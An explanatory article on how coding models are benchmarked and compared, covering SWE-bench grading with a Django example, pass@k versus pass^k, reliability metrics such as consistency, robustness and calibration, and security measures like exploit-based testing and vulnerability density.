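# How Coding Models Are Compared on Reliability, Across Architectures and Reasoning Modes

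## What is compared, and how a coding benchmark produces a score

A coding model is a language model that people use to write and change software. Evaluators usually compare such models with a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of programming tasks with an automatic check for each answer. They run several models on the tasks and publish a leaderboard that ranks the models by the percentage of tasks each one solved. Many readers want to know whether they can leave a model to work on code that matters to them. That depends on how consistently the model succeeds and on what it does to the code when it fails, and a single percentage gives little information about either.

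### One task, from bug report to verdict

SWE-bench set the pattern for this kind of testing. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from the public history of 12 Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. Users file issues, which are bug reports or requests for features. A programmer who has a fix submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes, and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve. The team started with about 90,000 pull requests and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests on the code before and after the human fix, and kept only the candidates in which at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks. SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers screened by hand, later became the more common choice. *Knowledge-Centric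 Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of the field, lists benchmarks derived from SWE-bench for Java, for visual interfaces and for adding features.

One of the tasks comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. In *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None*, Augustin reported that Django's standard login code did a little unnecessary work. A site can offer several ways of logging in. When a visitor used a different one, the standard code received no username or password, yet it still searched the database for a user without a name and then ran the password hasher, a deliberately slow computation. Augustin suggested stopping early if either the username or the password was missing.

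The system under test receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. In this example, the text nearly states the fix, so the task is easy. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reprints the human fix, which is two lines long. Across the full benchmark, the reference fixes change about 33 lines on average, in codebases that average about 3,000 files, so much of the work is finding the right place to edit.

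In a typical run, the model issues a command to search the code for the login function, and a surrounding program carries out the search and returns the result. The model then issues commands to open the file, edit it, and perhaps run some tests it has written itself. When the model stops, the surrounding program collects the edits as a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add. The model may well end with a message that it has fixed the issue, but that message doesn't affect the grade. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Claude's developer, Anthropic, distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome, which is the state of things at the end, and SWE-bench grades the outcome.

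A separate program grades the patch. It sets up a container (an isolated software environment with the right version of every component), applies the patch and runs the project's tests, as SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference* describes. It also adds the developers' own tests for the fix, according to *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026). The model has not seen these tests. A parser then reads each test's status from the output and, as *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) explains, compares it with a list that the benchmark's makers drew up in advance. The list contains fail-to-pass tests, which failed on the old code and should now pass, and pass-to-pass tests, which passed before and should still pass.

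Django's test file *test_auth_backends.py*, in the copy distributed by Debian, a version of Linux, has a test that tries to log in three times: with nothing, with only a username, and with only a password. The test passes if none of the attempts causes a database query or a call to the password hasher. Suppose a model follows the title of the issue, which mentions only the username, and writes a patch that stops early when the username is missing. The patch stops the two attempts without a username, but the test still fails because the attempt with only a username reaches the database.

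An older test in the same file checks that the hasher runs exactly once whether or not the user exists. Hashing takes time, so if it ran only for existing users, an attacker could tell from the response time which usernames are real. A patch that removed the waste by deleting the hasher call would fail this test.

A run fails if any test on the list fails, so either of the two faulty patches would score zero. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* lists other ways a run can end without success: the patch is empty or does not apply to the code, the container does not start, or time runs out. The task still counts toward the total in each of these cases, so a fault in the testing system can lower a score just as a bad patch does.

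The score is the percentage of tasks resolved. A system that resolves 400 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified scores 80%, and each task is worth 0.2 percentage points. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) points out that most research groups run each task once and report that fraction. They use it to estimate the pass rate, or pass@1, which is the probability that a single run solves a task, averaged over the tasks. Running every task several times and averaging the results gives a better estimate but costs more.

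Single-answer programming puzzles need a much simpler setup. HumanEval, an older benchmark that Jimenez and colleagues contrast with their own, consists mostly of self-contained problems that a few lines of code can solve. The model reads a description of one function and writes it, and a few tests check the result. The model doesn't search files or call tools. In the Django task, by contrast, the model still sees a mistake from the second step at every later step, and that mistake can spoil the later work. The program that carries out the searches and edits also affects the result.

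### The parts of a configuration

Leaderboards often print only a model's name next to the score, but the score measures a whole configuration: the model, its settings, the program around it and the service that runs it. Jarmak (2026) writes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that coding agents are commonly "evaluated as models but deployed as systems".

The model is a large neural network that reads text and produces more of it, one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word. At each step the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one according to its sampling settings. The best known setting is temperature, and raising it gives unlikely tokens a greater chance of being picked. At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token. In theory this makes every run identical, but small rounding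 differences in the hardware and software that run the model can still change which token it picks.

Many current models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate reasoning before the answer. Users can often set an effort level or limit the number of reasoning tokens, and the same model at low and high effort counts as two configurations.

Architecture is a property of the network that users cannot change. A dense model uses all its parameters (the numbers it learned in training) for every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token through only a few of them. A very large mixture-of-experts model can therefore do much less computation per token than a dense model of the same size.

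The scaffold is the program around the model that carried out the searches and edits in the Django task. It controls what the model sees, which tools it can call and when the run ends. In the scaffolds Bjarnason and colleagues describe, the model receives a context containing all the earlier messages at each step and generates a response that may include a tool call. The scaffold then adds the tool's result to the context for the next step. Some other scaffolds shorten or summarise the context when it grows long. Many authors call the scaffold a "harness", but the word is also used for the grading program, which is separate and plays no part in writing the patch.

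A configuration does not have to use the loop. In their first experiments, Jimenez and colleagues used a keyword-based search to pick likely relevant files, pasted them into the prompt with the issue, and had the model write the whole patch in one go. Later systems used tools on the same tasks and were graded by the same tests, so scores from the two set-ups measure rather different things.

The provider is whoever runs the model and returns its output. It may be the company that trained the model, a cloud firm, or, if the model's weights are public, the evaluator using their own machines. Bjarnason and colleagues ran two of their three models locally and used the third, Devstral-2, through the hosted service of its maker, Mistral. They tested each model with two scaffolds and at two temperatures, for a total of twelve configurations.

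The test suite is the set of automated tests that decides whether a solution passes or fails. The suite and the machine it runs on are not part of the configuration, but both can change its score. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, therefore documents its hardware and resource settings in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, which covers a newer benchmark of the same type. CAIS also checked its set-up by reproducing the scores that OpenAI had reported for one of OpenAI's models.

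### Three questions behind one number

A pass rate does not separate whether a system can ever solve a task from whether it solves the task every time, and it does not measure what happens when the system fails.

Suppose two configurations, A and B, are run repeatedly on the same ten tasks. A solves five of the tasks in every run and never solves the other five. B has a 60% chance of solving each task, and its runs are independent of one another. A's failures tend to break something that used to work, like the deleted hasher, while B's tend to leave the code about as it was, like the incomplete check.

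| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 50% | 60% |
| Tasks solved at least once in three runs | 50% | 94% |
| Tasks solved in all three runs | 50% | 22% |
| Runs in every 100 that break working code | 30 | 4 |

The correct ranking of A and B depends on the use. B leads on the leaderboard, and by a wider margin if only one of three attempts has to succeed, because its chance of failing all three is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%. If all three attempts have to succeed, A leads by more than two to one. However, someone who chose A for its steadiness would get the configuration that does more damage.

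The second and third rows are called pass@k and pass^k, where k is the number of runs. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents whose users need the same result each time. Jarmak similarly advises choosing the metric under which a failure means what it would mean in actual use. The 94% is only meaningful for a user who can tell the good patch from the bad ones, and in ordinary work nobody has a set of hidden tests to identify it.

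### Who relies on the rankings

Buyers are the most obvious audience. A firm that plans to let a coding model work unattended needs to know whether the model succeeds every time on code like its own, and the worst that a failed run is likely to do. A firm whose programmers read every patch before merging it can tolerate more failures if they are easy to spot. Neither firm can learn what it needs from a pass rate, but both usually have little other evidence.

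Developers who build products on top of models constantly compare configurations, often two versions of their own, to see whether changing a prompt, adding a tool, or swapping in a new model made things better or worse. The differences are small and the stakes of each decision are modest, so they need a comparison that is easy to repeat. Anthropic suggests keeping a separate suite of tasks the agent already handles, on which the pass rate should stay close to 100%, so that any drop signals a fault. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* advises against blocking a code change because of a single noisy run and recommends tracking the overall pass rate over many runs instead.

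Laboratories use the same scores to decide what to release and with which safeguards. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* says that benchmark results inform the company's deployment and safety decisions, including those under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling the risk of severe harm from its models. Whether a model can ever do a task matters a great deal for these decisions, because a laboratory that underestimates what its model can do may release it with too little protection. The laboratory also sells the model to people who care whether it succeeds every time, and one published percentage has to serve both purposes.

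### From task to rank

Between the Django issue and a line on a leaderboard lie a number of separate decisions. Jarmak treats evaluation as a chain of dependencies, in which a weakness at an early link can invalidate conclusions drawn further down. For a ranking, the links are roughly these:

1. Someone picks the tasks and the tests. If a test rejects correct patches, or a model saw the answer during training, no later averaging will repair it.
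2. The evaluator assembles the configurations. If two of them differ in model, scaffold and reasoning effort all at once, nobody can say which of the three produced the gap.
3. Each configuration runs on each task, once or many times. A single run cannot show whether a success would happen again.
4. The grading program turns each run into a pass or a fail, and other tools may look for security flaws or damage that the tests miss.
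5. A metric condenses the results into one number per configuration. As with A and B, the choice of metric can settle who comes out ahead.
6. The evaluator compares the numbers. Some of any gap is luck, both in how the runs went and in which tasks the benchmark happens to contain.
7. The configurations go into an order, which looks equally firm whether the gap between two neighbours is twenty points or a fifth of a point.
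8. A reader applies the order to work that was never in the benchmark, such as a private codebase in another language.

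## How reliability is measured

To measure reliability, an evaluator runs the same configuration on the same task several times and condenses the outcomes into a score.

### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

Pass@k requires at least one success in k runs, while pass^k requires all k runs to succeed. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) presented an unbiased estimator for pass@k, meaning one that is right on average however few runs there are. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for a benchmark of simulated customer service, where every customer with the same request should get the same result.

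Suppose an evaluator runs a task m times and c of the runs succeed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives both estimators, for any k up to m:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. The formulas count groups of k runs. With five runs, three successes and k = 2, there are ten pairs of runs. Three pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 30%. One pair contains two failures, so the estimate of pass@2 is 90%. The evaluator calculates these estimates for every task and averages each one across tasks.

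Substituting the observed success rate for the true probability gives biased estimates of pass@k and pass^k. With an observed rate of 60%, this method gives 0.6² = 36% for pass^2 and 1 − 0.4² = 84% for pass@2. Chen and colleagues showed that it consistently underestimates pass@k, and it overestimates pass^k. With a single run, for example, the observed rate is either 0 or 1, and squaring leaves it unchanged. If the true success probability is 0.6, the estimate of pass^2 therefore averages 60%, but the true value is 36%.

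Both estimators assume the runs are interchangeable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that this holds only if earlier attempts leave nothing behind that later attempts can access. For coding tasks, the evaluator can ensure this by starting every run from a fresh copy of the code.

Two models can each pass 60% of their runs on a benchmark of 100 tasks but differ in consistency. The steady model always solves the same 60 tasks and never solves the other 40. The erratic model solves each task with probability 0.6, independently on each run.

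| | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 60% | 60% |
| pass@5 | 60% | 99% |
| pass^5 | 60% | 8% |

The erratic model's figures are 1 − 0.4⁵ and 0.6⁵. A conventional leaderboard would show these models tied, although one dependably solves 60 tasks and the other only about eight.

A model with a pass rate of 60% can have a pass^5 anywhere from 8% to 60%, and a pass@5 anywhere from 60% to 99%, depending on how its chances of success vary across tasks. If every task has a 60% chance of success, pass^5 is 8% and pass@5 is 99%. If the model always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest, both are 60%. A published pass rate is therefore not enough to calculate pass^5, and raising it to the fifth power gives only the lowest possible value.

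Real coding systems fall in between. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) tested a repair system five times on 50 issues from SWE-bench Pro. The system resolved 54% of issues on average and 70% at least once. It failed every time on the other 30%, and succeeded in about 77% of runs on the issues it resolved at least once. If it had been as erratic as the model in the example, it would have resolved about 98% of issues at least once. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which tests coding agents on work other than fixing issues, used three runs and found that pass@3 scores were two to three times as high as pass^3 scores.

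With more runs, the two measures can differ much more. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 business-workflow tasks, which are not coding tasks. Kimi-K3 had the highest pass@20, at 93.89%, but its pass^20 was only 17.60%. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on pass rate and second on pass^20, with 46.89% against 47.53% for Claude Opus 5. The pass^20 figures use the plug-in estimate described above. A task that a model solved 19 times out of 20 adds 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, to this estimate, while the unbiased formula would add nothing. The reported figures are therefore somewhat higher than the share of tasks each model solved in all 20 runs.

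Pass^k never rises as k grows, so a pass^3 from one paper can't be compared with a pass^5 from another. It also mixes consistency with ability, because a model must be able to solve a task before it can solve it repeatedly. *SEATauBench* (2026), a customer-service benchmark in Southeast Asian languages, tries to separate the two by dividing pass^k by the pass rate. At k = 5, the steady model gets a ratio of 1 and the erratic model gets 0.13. But a model that always solves the same one task out of 100 and fails the rest also gets a ratio of 1, so the ratio means little without the pass rate.

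### Reliability as an engineering term

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Pass^k is a roughly similar measure, with k runs in place of the period. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability must define failure, describe the conditions in which the system will operate, and be backed by documented evidence. By that standard, a pass^5 score supports only a narrow claim, because the benchmark's tests define failure, its tasks and set-up are the conditions, and the evidence is five runs.

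Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a team at Princeton University, think the classical definition doesn't yet transfer to AI agents. An agent can reach the right outcome by an unsafe route, which makes "failure" ambiguous, and nobody knows the full range of requests it will meet. The team instead looked at what aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries measure, and arrived at four dimensions:

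- Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under identical conditions.
- Robustness is whether it keeps working when the conditions change a little.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence indicates when it will fail.
- Safety is how often it breaks rules and how bad the consequences are.

Twelve metrics measure these dimensions, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. The team left safety out of this average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would still get an excellent score. Pan and colleagues add two dimensions for systems that act on the world or keep a memory: whether people can stop and reverse a failure, and whether they can audit and constrain the system over time.

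### Consistency, and the model that always fails

The main consistency metric is outcome consistency. If s is the share of runs that succeed on a task, then the task's score is

outcome consistency = (2s − 1)² = 1 − 4s(1 − s)

and the model's score is the average over tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all the runs agree, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the split is three to two.

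The formula treats consistent failure the same as consistent success, so a model that fails every run of every task gets a perfect score. *SWE-NFI* (2026) found a case of such consistent failure when it tested agents on improving qualities of code other than its function. The agent Mini-SWE, using the model GPT-4.1, scored exactly 0.0 for improvement in all five repetitions. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) describes a more dangerous version, in which coding agents' failures are "confident, consistent, and silent". A user who took agreement between runs as a sign of correctness would accept the wrong patch.

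The outcome consistency score tends to rise as a model's success rate moves away from 50% in either direction. A model that solves each task with a probability of 5% has a true outcome consistency of 0.9² = 0.81, even though its runs are as unpredictable as they can be at that pass rate. The erratic model from the earlier example, with a 60% chance on every task, has a true value of 0.04. The formula in the main text always divides by 0.25, the maximum variance for a success rate of 50%. Rabanser and colleagues, however, present their metrics as independent of accuracy, and their appendix describes this one as normalised by the maximum variance possible "at a given accuracy level".

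There is also a problem with small numbers of runs. Suppose the true probability of success on a task is p and the evaluator makes K runs. The observed share s varies around p with variance p(1 − p)/K. Squaring turns this random variation into extra apparent consistency, and the average value of the estimate is

(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K

The second term is the error. For the erratic model with five runs, it is 4 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 5 = 0.192, which raises the expected score from 0.04 to about 0.23. Even a model with a 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2.

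The paper doesn't correct for this. It says that it uses the "biased sample variance", which is the source of the error. A correction would be easy: multiply s(1 − s) by K/(K − 1) before subtracting. (The acknowledgements thank four readers for finding a different mistake, in the calculation as an earlier preprint stated it, so scores from different versions of the paper may not match.)

The error equals one minus the true consistency, divided by the number of runs, K. With five runs, the expected score is 0.2 plus 0.8 times the true score, for any model and any mix of tasks. This shrinks the expected differences between models by a fifth but doesn't change their expected order, as long as every model has the same number of runs. The error would mislead someone who compared scores from a five-run study with scores from a twenty-run study, or who read a five-run score of 0.2 as slight consistency,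 since that is the expected score for a model with none.

Other consistency metrics in the framework measure how an agent reaches its result by comparing the types of action it takes across runs, the order of those actions, and the time and money each run uses. In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent asked to add input validation to a login form might start with the frontend on one run, backend checks on another, and tests on a third. All three runs might produce good code, but the variation makes review and rollback harder. Rabanser and colleagues accept that varied routes can be useful and suggest leaving these metrics out in those cases.

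### Robustness to rewording and other changes

Repeating a task under identical conditions tells an evaluator nothing about what happens when a user phrases the request differently. The Princeton team measures this with a ratio:

prompt robustness = min(accuracy on reworded tasks / accuracy on original tasks, 1)

GPT-4o reworded the tasks to imitate real typing, with abbreviations, fragments and occasional typos. A model that solves 60% of the original tasks and 54% of the reworded ones scores 0.9 (54/60).

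The ratio has some weaknesses. It compares totals, so a model that failed 20 tasks it had solved before the rewording, but solved 20 others it had failed, would score 1. The score is also capped at 1, so chance failures on the reworded tasks can lower it but chance successes can't raise it above 1. Even a perfectly robust model would therefore score slightly below 1 on average.

Two similar ratios cover tool faults and changes in data formats, and most models scored close to 1 on both. The test's design may partly explain the tool-fault scores. The team set the fault rate at 20% of calls, but in the pseudocode in the paper's appendix, the test program retries a faulty call up to three times before passing an error to the agent. The retries have success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, so all three fail about one time in ten. On this reading, the agent would face a fault in only about 2% of its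 calls.

*TREAT* (Gao, Li et al., 2025) evaluated 26 models on a range of programming work. In its robustness test, a model reads a program and predicts its output. The test then changes the program without changing what it computes, by renaming variables, rewriting conditions, inserting useless code, or adding incorrect comments and hints. Performance fell by an average of 14.1%. These changes would not have affected a model that followed the program's logic, so the drop suggests that the models rely partly on names and comments. It is unclear how far this applies to bug fixing, since predicting an output is a different task from writing a patch, and few codebases contain deliberately misleading comments.

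### Confidence as a warning

An unreliable model is much easier to work with if it can flag which results the user should check. To test this ability, Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after it finished a task. Many more sophisticated methods need access to a model's internals, which users of commercial models don't have.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual success. The evaluator sorts the tasks into groups (bins) by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its success rate:

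calibration = 1 − Σ (share of tasks in bin) × |success rate in bin − average confidence in bin|

Poor calibration can be harmful. In the paper's example, a team lets an agent block code changes whenever it is more than 85% confident that it has found a bug. If the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are correct only 55% of the time, it will block dozens of good changes.

A model that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its reports are useless for deciding which patches to read. Discrimination measures how well confidence separates successes from failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure.

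The Brier score combines the two. With confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and an outcome of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the framework's version is

Brier score = 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)²

The Brier score is reversed here from its original form, so higher is better. The paper compares an agent that always reports 70% confidence with one that reports 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. If both are right 70% of the time, the first scores 1 on calibration and 0.79 on Brier. The second scores 0.97 on Brier but only 0.875 on calibration, because it is slightly underconfident when right and overconfident when wrong. The second agent is clearly more useful, but calibration alone would rank it lower.

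Accuracy also affects this score. A model that always fails and always reports zero confidence gets a perfect Brier score, while one that succeeds half the time and always reports 50% confidence gets 0.75.

### What the Princeton team found

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026. Each model ran every task five times. The tasks came from GAIA and τ-bench, neither of which is a coding benchmark. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. An agent may write code to answer them, but only its final short answer counts. The τ-bench tasks simulate an airline's customer service and are graded on the final state of the booking database. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used the other 26.

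Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability rose much more slowly than accuracy, improving moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for all models, and the true values are even lower because using few runs inflates the estimates. Agents tended to choose the same types of action from run to run, but in a different order. Sensitivity to rewording varied a lot between models.

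Calibration improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's, but overconfidence on τ-bench remained common. Discrimination did not noticeably improve on GAIA and got worse in some of the newest models. For most models on τ-bench, accepting only the most confident results worked no better than accepting results at random.

Some of these findings depend on how the team built the score. Outcome consistency makes up a third of the consistency score and so only a ninth of overall reliability. The consistency score also measures how much the order of an agent's actions and its costs vary, and a user who only wants a correct patch may not care about either. The team acknowledges that its choice of metrics is subjective. For models that allow it, the team set the temperature to zero, which removes a major source of variation. It left reasoning models at their default settings. The team warns that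 its figures may therefore overestimate the reliability users would see at ordinary temperatures.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and the team suggests that this is because larger models know more ways to solve a problem and so vary more. But smaller models also fail more often, which may explain some of their consistency, since a model that fails a task every time gets a perfect score for outcome consistency on that task. The team offers a similar explanation for why some models were more consistent on harder GAIA questions. Readers therefore need the pass rates as well to tell whether a small model is consistently succeeding or failing.

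The study is therefore indirect evidence about coding. It shows that accuracy and reliability can differ in agents that use tools over many steps, as coding agents do. It doesn't show how much they differ when agents change a codebase and are graded by a test suite.

### Whether capable models make the metrics redundant

A sceptic might say that if models keep improving, measuring reliability will soon be unnecessary, because a model that solves every task is consistent and can report full confidence every time and be right.

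Rabanser and colleagues answer this objection in their appendix. They agree that it holds for a perfect model, but point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep building harder benchmarks as models improve. Two imperfect models with the same accuracy can behave very differently. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks, which its users can identify and route elsewhere, while the other fails on a different set each time.

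How much pass^k adds to the pass rate depends on the pass rate itself and on k. At a pass rate of 60%, pass^5 can lie anywhere between 8% and 60%. At 95% it lies between 77% and 95%, and at 99% between 95% and 99%. The objection that pass^k adds little therefore becomes stronger as models improve on a given benchmark, but it is weaker if the user needs longer runs of success. At a 99% pass rate, pass^100 could be as low as 37%.

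Evidence is mixed on whether the measures differ much in practice on coding tasks. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran four models five times each on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks and ranked them by how much their behaviour varied. Claude was the steadiest, followed by GPT-5, Gemini and Llama. On a subset of ten tasks, Claude resolved 58%, GPT-5 32% and Llama 4%, so ranking those three by accuracy would have given the same order.

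Zhou, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models*. They gave 16 models the 100 newest freely available problems from LeetCode, a website of programming puzzles with an automatic judge. Each model tried every problem five times with a detailed prompt and five times with a minimal one, making 16,000 runs in total. Each problem needs one self-contained Python solution, so the models had no tools or scaffold that could add variation. The paper reports the pass rate and the perfect stability rate, its name for pass^5.

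The two measures had a correlation of 0.985 across the 32 combinations of model and prompt. But the pass rates ranged from about 30% to 86%, and almost any two measures of success would correlate strongly over such a wide range. The differences show up among models with similar pass rates. With the detailed prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 53.8% of its runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 52.8%, but Gemini solved 36 problems in all five runs and Claude solved 43. With the minimal prompt, Gemini solved 33 problems in all five runs and Claude solved 47.

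Gemini's drop from 53.8% to 36% is the largest in the study, at 17.8 percentage points. The smallest is 2.4 points, for Qwen-Turbo, a weak model that either solved a given problem nearly every time or failed it nearly every time. The paper says the drop is largest for models in the middle of the accuracy range, which would make sense if their chances on individual problems were also middling. Its results fit this only loosely, since the four largest drops belong to configurations with pass rates of 54%, 69%, 74% and 86%.

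The gap also depends on the mix of problems. A problem that a model always or never solves adds nothing to the gap, so a benchmark of only trivial and impossible problems would make every model look consistent.

Zhou and colleagues also claim that the two measures can reverse a ranking, and their example is GPT-4.1 against its smaller sibling GPT-4.1-mini:

| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
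| Pass rate, detailed prompt | 59.6% | 58.4% |
| pass^5, detailed prompt | 47.5% | 50.0% |
| Pass rate, minimal prompt | 59.2% | 59.2% |
| pass^5, minimal prompt | 49.0% | 47.0% |

With the detailed prompt, GPT-4.1 has the higher pass rate but the lower pass^5, as the paper says. With the minimal prompt, the pass rates are equal and GPT-4.1 has the higher pass^5. Averaged over both prompts, the two models' pass^5 scores differ by a quarter of a point. Changing the prompt alone moved another model, o4-mini, from 75% to 69%, and even that difference was not statistically significant in the researchers' test.

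The pass^5 figure of 47.5% also can't be right as described. Pass^5 in this study is the share of 100 problems that a model solved in all five runs, so it has to be a whole-number percentage. The figure could be the average of two batches of runs, but the paper describes only one batch. The example therefore doesn't establish a reversal, although the idea behind it is sound and the comparison between Claude and Gemini illustrates it better.

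The printed values for the study's third measure, average variance, also don't match its definition. The paper defines the measure with the K/(K − 1) correction that the Princeton team left out. With five runs and 100 problems, the corrected value would have to be a multiple of 0.001, but the paper prints 0.0328 for GPT-4.1-mini with the detailed prompt. The printed values fit the uncorrected formula, which makes them a fifth too low.

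They are still useful because the Princeton team's outcome consistency equals one minus four times the uncorrected variance. With the detailed prompt, this gives 0.87 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.96 for Qwen-Turbo. Gemini solved 75 of the 100 problems in all five runs, and Qwen-Turbo solved 32 in all five.

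## How safety is measured

To measure safety, evaluators look for weaknesses in the code a model produces and check whether the model stayed within its permitted limits while it worked. A model can get a perfect pass^5 score by passing every test in all five runs, yet leave the same security hole in the code each time.

### Scanners and working attacks

The easiest way to look for weaknesses is with a static scanner, a program that reads code without running it and reports every match with a list of known bad patterns. One rule might flag any database query that includes text a visitor typed. Scanners are fast and give the same result every time. But Egli and Balebako (2026) point out in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* that scanners miss context and anything that only shows up when the code runs. For example, a scanner could pass a website that checks passwords correctly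 but lets any user open any other user's account.

Another way to measure safety is to run the program and attack it. In BaxBench, a model writes a complete backend, the part of a web service that runs on the server and handles the data. According to *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026), the evaluator launches each application in an isolated environment and sends it real requests that exercise its database and files. After the functional tests, the benchmark runs a set of prepared attacks, called exploits.

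A successful exploit proves that the application has a weakness. If every exploit fails, the application may still have weaknesses for which nobody wrote an attack. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025), a system that generates new tasks and exploits for this kind of benchmark, covers 11 types of weakness from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a much longer public catalogue. Almost all of its exploits worked against some generated applications and failed against others, so they can at least be used to distinguish between applications.

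### Code that is both correct and secure

A program that does nothing is perfectly secure. Shi and Zhang (2025), in *RESCUE*, make this point against the common practice of reporting only the share of samples that pass a security check. Among the methods they compared for making models write safer code, one called INDICT had a higher security rate than their own but the lowest pass rate of all. They therefore use SecurePass@k, which counts a sample only if it passes both the functional tests and the security check:

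SecurePass@k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of samples for a task and s is the number that are both correct and secure. This is the pass@k estimator with a stricter definition of success. Shi and Zhang report it for k = 1, where it is the share of samples that meet both conditions.

Larger values of k would be less suitable for measuring safety because, as with pass@k, the score is only useful to users who can pick out the good sample. For other users, a better measure is pass^k with the same strict definition of success, C(s, k) / C(n, k), which estimates the probability that all k samples succeed.

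Some papers also report how many of the correct solutions are secure, which can move in a different direction. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) compared BaxBench results with and without a system that gives the model security requirements. Each run covered 28 scenarios. FastAPI and Flask are toolkits for building web services. The direct call also used FastAPI.

| | Correct | Correct and secure | Secure among correct |
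|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call, without requirements | 26 | 17 | 65% |
| Direct call, with requirements | 21 | 18 | 86% |
| Agent, FastAPI, without | 23 | 16 | 70% |
| Agent, FastAPI, with | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| Agent, Flask, without | 24 | 18 | 75% |
| Agent, Flask, with | 19 | 16 | 84% |

The percentage in the last column improves in all three comparisons, but the number of correct and secure applications rises by one in the first and falls in the other two. With the requirements, the model produced five fewer working applications each time. If those that stopped working were insecure, the percentage would rise without any application becoming safer. The paper treats the percentage as descriptive only, because the sets of correct solutions differ. Changes of one or two applications out of 28 are too small to show that the requirements helped or hurt.

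The paper also seems to count some solutions as secure when their security was never assessed. In the direct call without requirements, 5 of the 28 solutions had no security assessment, and nine of the other 23 (39%) were insecure. Only 14 solutions therefore withstood an attack, but the paper counts 17 as correct and secure. At least three of those 17 seem to have qualified because no attack ran.

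In *SecPI*, Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) found an even larger difference between the two measures when they trained four open models to think about security as they write code. On BaxBench, the share of correct solutions that were secure rose by 23.3 points on average, but the share of all solutions that were both correct and secure rose by only 2.3 points. The models so rarely produced a working backend that the team had to train them on the benchmark's format before measuring their security. After training, the best model, QwQ 32B, produced correct and secure solutions 22% of the time on BaxBench and 62% of the time on CWEval, another benchmark that uses exploits.

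In the same study, merely asking for secure code in the prompt also lowered the scores of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on ordinary programming problems, by 6.2% and 4.1%. Two security scores are therefore comparable only if both prompts mentioned security or neither did.

### Findings per file, or per resource

Shaw (2026), in *Compared to What?*, used scanners to study infrastructure as code, which consists of files that list the cloud resources a service needs, such as servers, storage and access rights. A tool then creates the resources exactly as the files describe them. Shaw's benchmark, GenIaC-SecBench, has 60 simple scenarios that need a single service and 40 complex ones that combine many. Twelve configurations produced 1,196 files, in which three scanners reported 38,803 findings.

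A model that writes more code gives the scanners more to flag. Shaw therefore divides the findings by the number of resources the file declares, and calls the result vulnerability density. The choice of denominator changes the order of the models:

| | Critical and high-severity findings | Median density, simple tasks | Median density, complex tasks | Mean density, complex tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
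| Claude Opus 4.6 | 573 | 4.00 | 0.68 | 4.38 |
| GPT-5 | 484 | 3.25 | 1.25 | 5.49 |
| Mistral | 308 | 5.00 | 5.57 | 8.49 |
| phi3 | 0 | undefined | 4.33 | 4.33 |

Claude Opus 4.6 has nearly twice as many serious findings as Mistral, but on complex tasks its median density is only about an eighth of Mistral's. (The first column covers two of the scanners, because the free version of the third does not rate severity.)

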